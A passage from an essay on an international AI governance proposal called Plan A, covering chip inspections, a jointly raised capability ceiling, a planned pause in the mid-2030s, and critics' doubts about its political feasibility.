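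The planners think inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country using the remaining hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. MIRI's draft treaty would stop development for as long as necessary, possibly for decades. Under Plan A, companies keep improving their models up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when the models are at about the level of the most brilliant people, and have those AIs work on the safety problem inside closely guarded data centres. The planners are in a hurry because they don't expect the agreement to hold. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and better algorithms would make the hidden chips more dangerous each year.

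Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says Plan A is, at its most basic level, an arms control deal, "an old and simple idea". Hibbard already wanted international inspectors in 2003. Plan A adds the detail that governments lacked when they first became interested.

The politics is still the weakest part. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that individual planners give Plan A only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and that by their own analysis the agreement would have about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. A reader of the announcement asked why a government frightened enough to make such a deal would leave AI in private hands instead of taking over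 the companies.

Alexander answers such doubts by arguing that governments change course in a crisis and then use whatever plan is ready. That is a better argument for preparing early than for expecting Plan A to succeed. He thinks the equipment for monitoring data centres would take another year or two to develop, even if both governments wanted the deal tomorrow.
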